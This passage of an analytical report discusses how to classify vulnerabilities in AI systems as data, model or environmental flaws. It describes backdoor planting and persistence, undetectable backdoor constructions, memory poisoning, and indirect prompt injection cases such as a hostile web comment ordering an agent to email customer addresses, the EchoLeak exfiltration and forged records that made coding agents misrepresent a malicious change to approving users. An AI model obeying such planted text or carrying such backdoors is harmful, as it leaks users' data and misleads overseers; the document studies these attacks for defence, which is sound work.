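Every additional question gives two analysts another chance to disagree. Suppose they agree on any single question 90% of the time, and that their disagreements are independent. If they choose one label from each of the two simple groupings, they would agree on the whole classification 0.9² = 81% of the time. With NIST's five dimensions, they would agree 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Pispa and Halunen's scheme requires nine answers (one phase, a yes or no on each of seven qualities, and one level), so they would fully agree 39% of the time.

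The 90% figure is invented, and real questions vary in difficulty. Analysts will rarely disagree about whether a system is predictive or generative, but they may well disagree about whether an attack damages reliability or robustness. The comparison also makes the simple groupings look slightly better than they are, because people can agree on the word "environmental" while meaning different things by it. Analysts who disagree about one of NIST's dimensions still agree on the other four, which may be all they need.

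So the detail is worth recording when someone will act on it. A team that tests a model needs to know whether its hypothetical attacker can see the parameters, and a team that investigates a break-in needs to know the order of events. For a first report of a fault, two labels are enough, plus one question from the asset-centred approach: what else could this flaw let someone read or change? The question would add one line to the form, and the answer would have alerted the training team to the bug in the camera link.

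## Can a data vulnerability be told apart from a model vulnerability?

The bug in the camera link could carry a weakness from the saved frames into the next model's parameters, making it hard to say whether the weakness lies in the data or the model.

Critics of the split argue that data and model vulnerabilities usually can't be told apart, because training computes a model from its data, so any data flaw that matters becomes a flaw in the model. Defenders reply that the two still need different repairs. One way to test this is to ask which single change would have stopped each attack. The answer varies by attack, and for backdoors it also depends on the date.

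### A backdoor outlasts its data

Suppose the signal reader in the yellow-dot attack is a linear model, and one of its inputs is 1 when the picture contains a yellow dot and 0 when it doesn't. The attacker's training pictures show "wait" signals with a dot, labeled "walk". Training on each one lowers the weight on that input, until it reaches −5. Adding a dot to a clean "wait" signal with a score of +2 then drops the score to −3, and the robot crosses.

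The company then finds the pictures and deletes them, but the model still has the weight of −5. More training on clean pictures doesn't change this weight either, because training corrects each weight in proportion to its input, and the dot input is 0 in every clean picture.

Deep networks use the same weights for many patterns, so clean training may disturb a backdoor by accident, but it can't be relied on to do so. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a backdoored agent that browses websites. The researchers trained it further on data from the source they had poisoned, with every malicious example removed, and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. In a customer-service agent, a backdoor worked more than 90% of the time even after training on thousands of clean examples. The original training data was heavily poisoned (25% of examples for the web agent and 50% for the customer-service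 agent), so a backdoor planted with fewer poisoned examples might wear off sooner.

The company could delete the pictures and train a new model from scratch, at the full cost of training. But this works only if it finds all the poison, because any left in the data puts the trigger back into the new model (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*).

A defender who knows the trigger can instead repair the model itself, by training it on examples that pair the trigger with the right answer. In these examples the dot input is 1, so training can correct that input's weight. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this with language models by inserting the trigger into ordinary text and leaving the rest unchanged.

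Defenders usually don't know a backdoor's trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore tests installing a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, in the hope that it displaces the unknown one, and then training the harmless one away. Over 115 experiments, installing the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) instead edits the weights directly, with no further training. It also found that removing a backdoor can make a model more harmful, because the backdoor overlaps with the part of the model that governs refusals.

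Removing the pictures before training would have stopped the yellow-dot attack, but after training only a repair to the model works. The attack therefore gets both the data and model labels. The critics are right about where the flaw ends up, but the company still has to both repair its current model and clean the collection so that the next model doesn't inherit the backdoor.

### Backdoors without bad data

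An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a model's weights. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares one such method, BadEdit, with methods that poison training text, and applies the same clean-up training to all the resulting models. The comparison makes sense because the defender's task is similar once the backdoor is in place. *Securing AI Systems* lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately, but maps both to the same ATLAS technique for planting a backdoor.

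Data and model vulnerabilities differ in what would have prevented the attack. Checking the training data can't catch BadEdit, which changes the model's weights directly. If the attacker changed the model's file on the company's server, tighter access or a fingerprint check on the file would have stopped the attack, so the vulnerability was environmental. If the attacker was the firm that the company paid to train the model, the company has to look for the backdoor in the finished model.

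A backdoor in a model may be impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can do this in a way the bank can't detect, and give two constructions with different guarantees.

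The first method works with any model and uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The firm adds a checker to the model, which treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. On ordinary applications, the check fails and the original model decides. If the signature is valid, the checker switches the answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the switch.

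This proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It applies when the bank only tests the model's answers. A bank that reads the code might notice the checker but still couldn't trigger it.

The second construction hides the backdoor from a bank that can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes many random waves from the input and learns how much weight to give each one. An honest firm draws the random numbers for the waves from a bell curve, while the dishonest firm uses a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding that direction to an input flips the sign of every wave, and therefore the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues show that detecting the regularity is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which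 are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If those problems are hard, no efficient program can tell the dishonest model from an honest one.

In this second case, the firm uses the right data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. There is no bad picture or label to delete, so this is the clearest evidence that a backdoor need not be a data vulnerability. Goldwasser and colleagues also doubt that an attacker could get the same guarantee by poisoning data, because statistical checks of the model would probably reveal the poison.

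The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. The second construction covers only networks with one layer of random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether its backdoor would survive further training. They show that the first construction's backdoor can survive it, since any network can be rewritten as a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and that the standard training method can't change. The second construction's key is also easy to steal, since anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

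The bank has two defences. It can supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the firm followed the procedure. This makes the firm's work much more expensive, and is much harder to arrange if the bank is paying for the firm's expertise as well as its computers. Or the bank can add random noise to each application several times and average the answers, which cancels changes much smaller than the noise. But the firm can plan for larger changes if it knows how much noise to expect, and too much noise spoils the model's ordinary decisions. Choosing an honest firm, which is an environmental change, would also have worked. The attack can therefore have both a model label and an environmental label, but not a data label.

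An investigator who finds a backdoor in a finished model may not be able to tell which of these routes introduced it. Berghoff and colleagues recommend that developers document how they gather their data so that they can trace later problems. Without such records, there may be no way to check whether the backdoor came from the data or the model.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the data are partly responsible for adversarial examples, although these seem to be a model vulnerability because they work even when nobody has tampered with the data.

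They call a feature useful if it tends to agree with the right answer. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* computed from the picture *x* is useful when the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is non-robust if an attacker who may make only small changes δ can push that average below zero:

E[ min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] < 0

The shape of a pedestrian signal is a robust feature. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of "wait" signals may be useful but non-robust, since an attacker could reverse it without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features.

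Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by building a training set from adversarial examples. For example, they changed a picture of a dog very slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new model on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

They assigned wrong labels both at random and by a fixed rule that gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a model that learned the visible shapes would give the wrong answer every time. The table shows accuracy on normal pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

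| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 tests in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The effect is therefore real, although its size under the fixed rule varies.

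The result suggests that the vulnerability is in the data, because only the tiny changes connected the pictures to their new labels. If those changes had exploited a quirk of the first model, the second model would have learned the quirk and failed on normal pictures. Since the second model did fairly well on them, the changes must have contained patterns that normal pictures of cats also contain.

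### Faults of one model alone

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) explains part of the result differently, suggesting that the small changes may also carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features. When the labels were random, Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to these traces. Assigning labels by a fixed rule guards against this, because the robust features then point to the wrong label.

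*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples exploit a fault in one particular model and don't use features of the data at all. Nakkiran trained one target model and ten others for the same task, then altered pictures so that they fooled the target while the other ten still got them right. The attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained model gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule test with these pictures, and the new model learned nothing useful from them. It got only 2.5% of normal pictures right, compared with 23.7% when the test used standard adversarial examples.

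Nakkiran also gave an example in which either of two changes would have prevented the vulnerability. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large changes to the pixels. But a network trained until it has memorised the wrong labels learns such a contorted decision boundary that a change of 0.01 per pixel flips almost every answer. Correcting the labels would repair the data, and stopping the training early would repair the model. Since either would prevent the problem, it counts as both a data vulnerability and a model vulnerability.

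Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, accepted much of this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Their point was that fixing the bugs in models won't be enough while models also rely on brittle features. They had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that these examples come purely from the dataset.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They attacked one model and checked whether the altered pictures also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting points. If the other models' outputs hardly changed, they counted the example as a bug. Bugs made up about 40% of the successful examples when the attack could change each colour value by up to 3 steps out of 255, and 0.2% when the limit was 8 steps. Strong attacks, at least with the standard method, therefore rely almost entirely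 on features that several models share.

The two kinds of vulnerability can also respond differently to the same repair. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours parameters that still work after small shifts. It cut the share of bugs at 3 steps from about 40% to 16%, but did not make the model's features harder to manipulate. Adversarial training helped with both.

If brittle features come from the data, cleaning the data ought to help. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding each picture so that it kept only the features a robust model used. Crawford and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10:

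| Training | Normal pictures | Attack of 3 steps | Attack of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original data | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary training, cleaned data | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Cleaning the data helped against weak attacks but hardly at all against stronger ones. Crawford and colleagues found that the model trained on cleaned data was again using brittle features, and they conclude that features depend on how a model processes its input as well as on the dataset. The cleaning also required an adversarially trained model to determine what to keep. A company that has such a model could use it directly, so repairing the data is not really an alternative to repairing the model.

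Other recent work puts the cause partly or mainly in the model. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks pack more features into their internal numbers than those numbers can hold separately, so the features overlap. Suppose 80 other features each overlap with "walk" by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises "walk" by 80 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.4, although each of the 80 has changed only slightly. In small artificial networks, more packing generally made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced the packing. In a real image model, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduced the packing, and only indirectly.

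The data had a role even here, because Gorton and Lewis controlled the packing by changing how often each feature appeared in the training examples. This is easy with artificial data, but nobody can control how often a natural feature, such as whiskers, appears in photographs of cats.

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined pictures that no attacker had altered. On about 4% to 5% of ImageNet's test pictures, an ordinary model was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right. Trimming 2% from the edges corrected the ordinary model's errors on about a third of these pictures but caused errors on almost as many others. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by finding and removing the bad pictures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the relation between the model and the data.

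The case of the robot's stickers therefore still counts as a model vulnerability. The data help explain why the weakness exists, but of the two repairs, only changing how the model trains works well against strong attacks.

### Training data that leak through the model

Sometimes the attacker wants the data and uses the model to get it. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on. If the robot company's model classifies one photograph of a customer's doorstep with 99% confidence and similar ones with about 80%, the attacker may guess that the company trained on the first. If a model was trained on the records of a clinic's patients, correctly guessing that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they were a patient there.

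Data extraction goes further and recovers the content itself. Suppose the company trains a language model on old delivery notes, one of which contains "door code 4471". An attacker who types the beginning of the note may get the model to complete it. Vassilev and colleagues list both attacks as privacy compromises, separately from poisoning.

Here the attacker harms the data, but that doesn't make the vulnerability data-based. The doorstep photographs are accurate and the company needs them, so it can't prevent membership inference by removing them all. It can repair the model instead, by training it in a way that limits the influence of any one record, though this usually makes the model less accurate. For the door code, the company could either delete codes from the notes before training, since the model doesn't need them, or train the model not to memorise rare strings. If either would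 have been enough, the vulnerability gets both labels. Deleting the codes is simpler and also protects the notes from other thieves.

As with backdoors, deleting the record after training is too late. *Hard to Forget* (2021) cites an argument by Veale, Binns and Edwards that the law could treat a model as personal data in its own right. If so, a customer's deletion request might extend to the model. Full retraining is expensive, and cheaper ways to remove a record's influence can be attacked. *Hard to Forget* describes users who submit data designed to make removal slow and then ask the company to delete it.

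### False entries in retrieval stores and memory

Many language-model systems look up stored text as they work. A retrieval system searches a store of documents for passages related to the user's request and adds them to the model's input. An agent with memory does the same with notes it saved in earlier sessions. Like a false entry in the robot's map, a planted note reaches the model as part of its input, so the attack works without the model being trained on the note.

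Suppose a customer tells the delivery company's agent that parcels for 12 Mill Lane now go to the shed at number 14, and the agent saves this as a note. A week later someone asks the agent to plan a delivery to number 12. The memory program finds the note, the model reads it, and the parcel goes to the shed. The attack fails if the agent doesn't save the note, doesn't retrieve it, or doesn't act on it.

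Getting a planted entry saved is easier for the attacker than getting it to take effect. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested an attack called GhostWriter on several memory systems and models. On average, the systems stored the planted entry 98% of the time, and the attack took effect 60% of the time. Only two systems, both of which rewrite material before saving it, sometimes failed to store the entry. Whether a stored entry is retrieved depends on the request. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), one memory manager retrieved poisoned entries for 90–95% of requests on a closely related subject, but for only 3–8% of more distant ones.

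*MemoryDojo* (2026) planted the same poisoned entries in the memory of agents that ran on different models. With a memory system called Letta, an agent running GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the entries every time but did what the attacker wanted in only 15.09% of cases. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved them 72.21% of the time but did what the attacker wanted in 46.26% of cases. The model that managed the memory changed along with the agent's own model, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the difference. Such rates may also be lower outside the laboratory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack's success rates, above 70% on most datasets, came largely from idealised settings.

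These results partly support the critics, since the harm from a false entry depends heavily on the model that reads it. A different model might have ignored the note about the shed, and then the company wouldn't have needed to repair the data. But the attacker could rewrite the note to suit the new model, whereas deleting it works with any model. Deletion also takes effect at once, unlike deleting the training data that caused a backdoor. The vulnerability is therefore data-based, and the company should also search for any later notes that the agent based on the false one.

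## Is a hostile instruction in a web page a model or an environmental vulnerability?

The delivery company can delete the false note about the shed from its own store, but it can't delete a hostile comment on someone else's web page. Such a comment may contain an order to the agent as well as false information. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a language model will read while working for someone else. An agent that follows such an instruction has a vulnerability, but researchers disagree about whether it lies in the model, the agent's permissions or the content.

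### How an agent comes to follow the wrong instruction

Suppose the company's planning agent can open web pages, read the customer database and send emails. An operator asks it to find out which roads will close tomorrow and to reschedule the deliveries. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop such an agent runs. The agent's program combines the developer's standing instructions and the operator's request into one text, the context, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, here a request to open the council's page on roadworks. The program opens the page, adds its contents to the context and sends everything to the model again. The loop repeats until the model decides the task is complete.

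An attacker has left a comment on the council's page telling AI agents to email tomorrow's delivery addresses to an outside account. The comment reaches the model in the same stream of text as the operator's request. The model's next tool call will send out the addresses only if the model treats the comment as part of its orders rather than as something a stranger wrote about roadworks.

Choi and colleagues write the model's output as LLM(*I*, *D*), where *I* is the instructions and *D* is the data the agent has collected. The attack works when adding the attacker's text *a* to the data has nearly the same effect as adding it to the instructions:

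LLM(*I*, *D* + *a*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *a*, *D*)

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands in SQL, a database language, into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. The article explains that a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. It gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

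### Three diagnoses

Developers who see this as a failure of the model try to train it better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes training a model to distinguish privileged instructions from content with less authority, and to resist instructions in that content. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports significant progress in making its browser agent resistant. It says the task is hard because any page, advertisement or script may contain an instruction, and a browser agent that accepts one can take many different actions.

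David C also traces the problem to the model but doubts that training will remove it. The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary one, but David C thinks they can't fully repair a language model. The article therefore advises limiting the agent's actions with ordinary code, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

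One simple rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an agent's rights should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. After reading a public comment, the planning agent would have only a stranger's rights, so it couldn't look up customers' addresses.

On this diagnosis, the danger comes from a combination of permissions. According to *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), an attacker who wants to steal data needs an agent that reads something the attacker can write, has access to private information, and can send information out. The company could remove any of these abilities. For instance, one agent could read the roadworks page without access to the database, and another could plan the routes. But *Threat Modeling for AI* points out that one agent's output becomes another's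 input, so the planning agent would still have to treat the first agent's report as untrusted.

The remaining diagnosis is that the content is corrupt, so a filter should remove hostile text before the model reads it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is partly for this. Besides filtering, Microsoft marks untrusted text for the model and has developed a system that controls where information can flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

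Training changes the model, while permissions and filters are part of the environment. The company can correct the note about the shed in its own memory store, but it doesn't control the council's website, so it can only change how its system handles the page. This distinguishes the hostile comment from the note, although the comment could also be called a data vulnerability because the agent looks up both. If the agent saves the comment in its memory, the company has a data problem as well.

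### How well trained models resist

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, which report a new model's test results. In February 2026, Anthropic published rates for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

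If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so some test cases must have resisted nearly every attempt while others failed after only a few. A company can't tell from the average which kind its own agent resembles.

Later models did much better, at least on other tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's system card. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 worked as a browser agent without added protections, the attack success rate was 3.7%. The rate fell to zero across 129 scenarios when Anthropic added one program that scans incoming text for hidden instructions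 and another that blocks dangerous actions. The best result therefore came from all three repairs together, so it doesn't show that training alone was enough. The 129 scenarios also cover only a small part of what attackers might try.

Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most resistant yet on an external test of these attacks. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the system card disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test, with a rate of 2.6%, so whether resistance improved depends on the test.

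More capable models aren't always more resistant. Sonnet 5, from a smaller line of Claude models, had a rate of only 0.93% as a browser agent without the added programs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for agents, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama was more vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter version. Developers apparently have to train specifically for resistance.

Even a 2% attack success rate may be too high for an agent with broad permissions. If 1,000 companies' agents were each as vulnerable as the average case in Gray Swan's test, an attacker with 15 attempts at each would succeed against about 20. PYMNTS describes an earlier Anthropic rate of 1% as a meaningful risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, which is close to David C's view.

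### Filters and limits against an attacker who adapts

Many published tests use the same hostile text every time, so a filter can do well by learning to recognise it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which the attacker adapts. A language model reviews which earlier texts worked, suggests why the others failed, and writes a new one. It does this six times for each goal. It has no access to the internals of the agent or its defences, only to how often each text succeeds.

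The tasks came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as paying bills, posting messages and booking travel. The table gives results for agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly vulnerable model. The figures for lost work come from harmless tasks with no attacker present. The entries for the two filters and Progent, though, cover all the models tested.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless work lost |
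|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.4% | – |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| DRIFT | Keeps the agent to a plan based on the user's request, and uses a model to spot conflicting instructions | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may call | 7.7% | Up to 7 percentage points |

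PIGuard had blocked all the fixed attacks, so a test without adaptive attacks would have made it look perfect. The filters also removed harmless text that the agent needed. Limiting the agent's actions gave better protection and, in Progent's case, interfered less with the agent's work.

Attack success also depended on how much the user's request specified. Ma and colleagues compared fully specified requests, such as changing an address to one the user supplies, with open-ended requests that leave the action to outside content, such as doing whatever is on an online to-do list. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded against 17.3% of the fully specified requests and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. When the user has asked the agent to follow a list, a hostile item can look like any other item, so the filter has no obvious command to detect. DRIFT and Progent kept the success rate at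 or below 11% for every kind of request.

This favours permissions over filters, though the model still makes a large difference. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence. Ma and colleagues also cite work by Nasr and others in which much stronger attackers, who knew the defence and could see the model's weights, pushed success rates against many published defences back above 90%.

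### CaMeL and what it costs

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes the idea of limiting actions further. It builds on a design by Willison in which a privileged model plans tool calls without reading untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but can't use tools.

For the roadworks request, the privileged model would see only the operator's words. It would write a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the council's page, have the quarantined model list the closed roads, and move the affected deliveries. The hostile comment might mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot send email. CaMeL also records where each piece of information came from and checks this before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a company merely allows its agent to send email, an attacker can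 disguise stolen data as a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can refuse the call because of where the data came from.

CaMeL gives strong protection, but papers disagree about how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* says that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences and calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival design, found that CaMeL stopped every attack on agents running GPT-4o-mini but cut the number of harmless tasks they completed by more than half. Without a defence, those agents completed 63.54% of the harmless tasks, and 30.66% of attacks succeeded.

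Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that it reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. The share of tasks completed fell from 63.2% to 28.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 70.2% to 40.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A plan that the model makes before reading anything can't easily adapt to what the agent then finds. This is especially a problem for open-ended requests, where the user wants the next step to depend on the content.

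A design that loses half the tasks comes close to not using the agent at all, which doesn't count as a repair. But Progent and ROPE each lower task completion by at most 7 percentage points. ROPE, designed by some of the *AutoDojo* researchers, tracks whether the details of a sensitive action came from the user. CaMeL's lost tasks alone are therefore not a good reason to reject permissions as a repair.

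*INFUSE* gives some evidence for the opposite view. It tested two ways of restricting privileges on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each arm of the experiment, and neither measurably improved security. Only Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injected instructions, did. However, *INFUSE* didn't install the whole of CaMeL. It adapted CaMeL's central idea into a check on the commands an agent runs, and it limits its conclusion to its own adaptations. The result shows that a company can restrict the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that restrictions fail in general.

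The two studies also classify defences differently. *INFUSE* counts Meta-SecAlign as a model defence. Ma and colleagues put SecAlign, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign, in their "system-level" group with Progent and CaMeL because it teaches the model to ignore instructions in data. But they group training that teaches the model to prioritise more privileged messages with prompt-based defences. Classifying defences by what the developer has to change is clearer, since both methods require retraining the model.

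### When the injected text contains no instruction

All these repairs concern orders hidden in data, but an attacker can also supply false data that looks trustworthy. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. An email program, for example, gives the agent each message with a sender's name, which the program itself fills in, and a body, which anyone can write. If the attacker imitates the program's format in the body of one email, the model may see a second email from a trusted colleague. With *T* for the trusted part of the data and *U* for the untrusted part, the attack works when:

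LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *a*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *a*, *U*)

The agent still does what the user asked, but uses information the attacker forged. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on records in JSON, a common format for exchanging data. The models returned the forged information in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests. The imitated formatting didn't have to be exact, because models tolerate punctuation errors that an ordinary program would reject.

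Training a model against hostile instructions does little to protect it from forged data. Agents running GPT-5.2 followed injected instructions 0.2% of the time but acted on forged data 49.1% of the time. With CaMeL, the rate for forged data was still 23–25%, because the quarantined model can pass on a false value that the plan then uses. Choi and colleagues think precise rules about which data may influence which action could stop the attack, but such rules are hard to write for an agent with many tools.

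Human approval didn't reliably help either. In one demonstration, a forged record made three coding agents treat a malicious software change as one they had already reviewed. Each agent asked the user for permission before accepting the change, but it based its explanation on the forged record, so the request looked safe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make the three agents, acknowledged the reports.

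A change to the surrounding software worked better. When the program added a random code to the name of each genuine field, so that an attacker couldn't predict it, forged JSON records succeeded at most 3% of the time. The models' accuracy on harmless questions stayed about the same or fell by a few points. On web pages, adding a code stopped the attack only if the attacker didn't guess it, and the method can't protect text without named fields. Where it applies, it is an easy fix in the environment for what looks like a failure of the model to read correctly.

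### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. Franklin and colleagues summarise a 2025 case study by Reddy and Gujral in which a single crafted email got past Copilot's internal classifiers. Copilot then sent its entire privileged context, everything it had gathered for the task, to a Microsoft Teams address controlled by the attacker.

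Microsoft recorded the flaw in the CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-32711, described it as "AI command injection", and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The description resembles "SQL injection", the older term for an attack on databases. It therefore invites the comparison that David C warns about, because it suggests that programmers can restore a boundary between commands and data. Franklin and colleagues treat the same case as a confused deputy, which draws attention to what Copilot could read and send.

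EchoLeak gets both a model label and an environmental label. A model that ignored the email's instructions would have stopped the attack, and so would a rule against sending private material to an unapproved address. The existing filter could also have stopped it, but failed. The comment on the roadworks page gets both labels too.

The two labels don't always matter equally. For an agent that acts, the company should look to the environment first, because a limit on the agent's actions works however the attacker words the instruction, while training only makes success less likely. The hidden line in the CV is different because the harm is the model's recommendation itself. The attack can succeed without access to an email account or database, so there may be no permission to remove. The recruiter would need a more resistant model, a filter that finds hidden text, or a person who reads the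 CVs.

### Classifying the hostile environment

Franklin and colleagues divide hostile content by the part of the agent's work it targets. They call such content a trap, and describe it as a change to the environment that turns the agent's own abilities against it. The examples here are for the delivery company:

| Type of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | A web page contains an instruction that agents can read but people can't see |
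| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | A supplier's page uses authoritative language to make its unsafe battery seem the standard choice |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | A customer gets the agent to save a false note about a delivery address |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email makes the agent send out customers' details |
| Systemic | Several agents at once | A false report of an empty road sends every company's robots down it |
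| Human-in-the-loop | The person overseeing the agent | A hijacked agent gives the operator a harmless-looking summary of a dangerous route |

This is more informative than "environmental" alone because it separates a false memory, which the company can delete, from a crowd of robots on one road, which no single company can prevent. It also covers content with no command, such as the battery page, which filters for instructions would miss. People also disagree about whether such content amounts to social engineering of the model.

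The types overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. An invisible comment that makes the agent send addresses by email is content injection in how it enters and behavioural control in what it does, so two people could classify it differently. Content injection and behavioural control are fairly well understood, but the systemic and human-in-the-loop types are more theoretical, and many of the categories have no standard test. Even for the better-studied types, the success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. In one set of tests that Franklin and colleagues cite, simple injections partly took over web agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal far less often.

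Although the trap is in the environment, Franklin and colleagues don't assume that responsibility for it lies there too. Their proposed repairs include training, filters and monitoring of the agent's output, as well as web standards for marking content meant for AI and reputation scores for websites. They also want the law to distinguish content that an agent merely misunderstands from content designed to hijack it. If a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, it is unclear whether its operator, the model's developer or the website's owner is liable.

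Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, use three layers: perceptual (what the agent takes in), cognitive (how it reasons) and executive (how it controls its actions). They say a weakness in one layer can spread to the next. The comment on the roadworks page affects all three layers, because the agent reads it, accepts it as an order and then sends the email.

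The layers correspond roughly to the three diagnoses. A filter works on perception, training on reasoning, and permissions on action. If so, the diagnoses describe different points where a defender can interrupt the same attack, which explains why Anthropic got its best result by combining defences. Radanliev and colleagues likewise conclude that no single defence protects every layer.

Their evidence is much stronger for perception than for reasoning or action. They reviewed 78 studies, but their own experiments used two standard methods for making adversarial examples against image classifiers, and they present the risks to the other two layers largely as hypotheses. Two reviewers agreed closely when they recorded features of each study, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Those features included the type of attack and the defence but not which layer was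 at fault, so it is unclear whether people would assign layers as consistently.

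## Does the line between physical and digital attacks hold?

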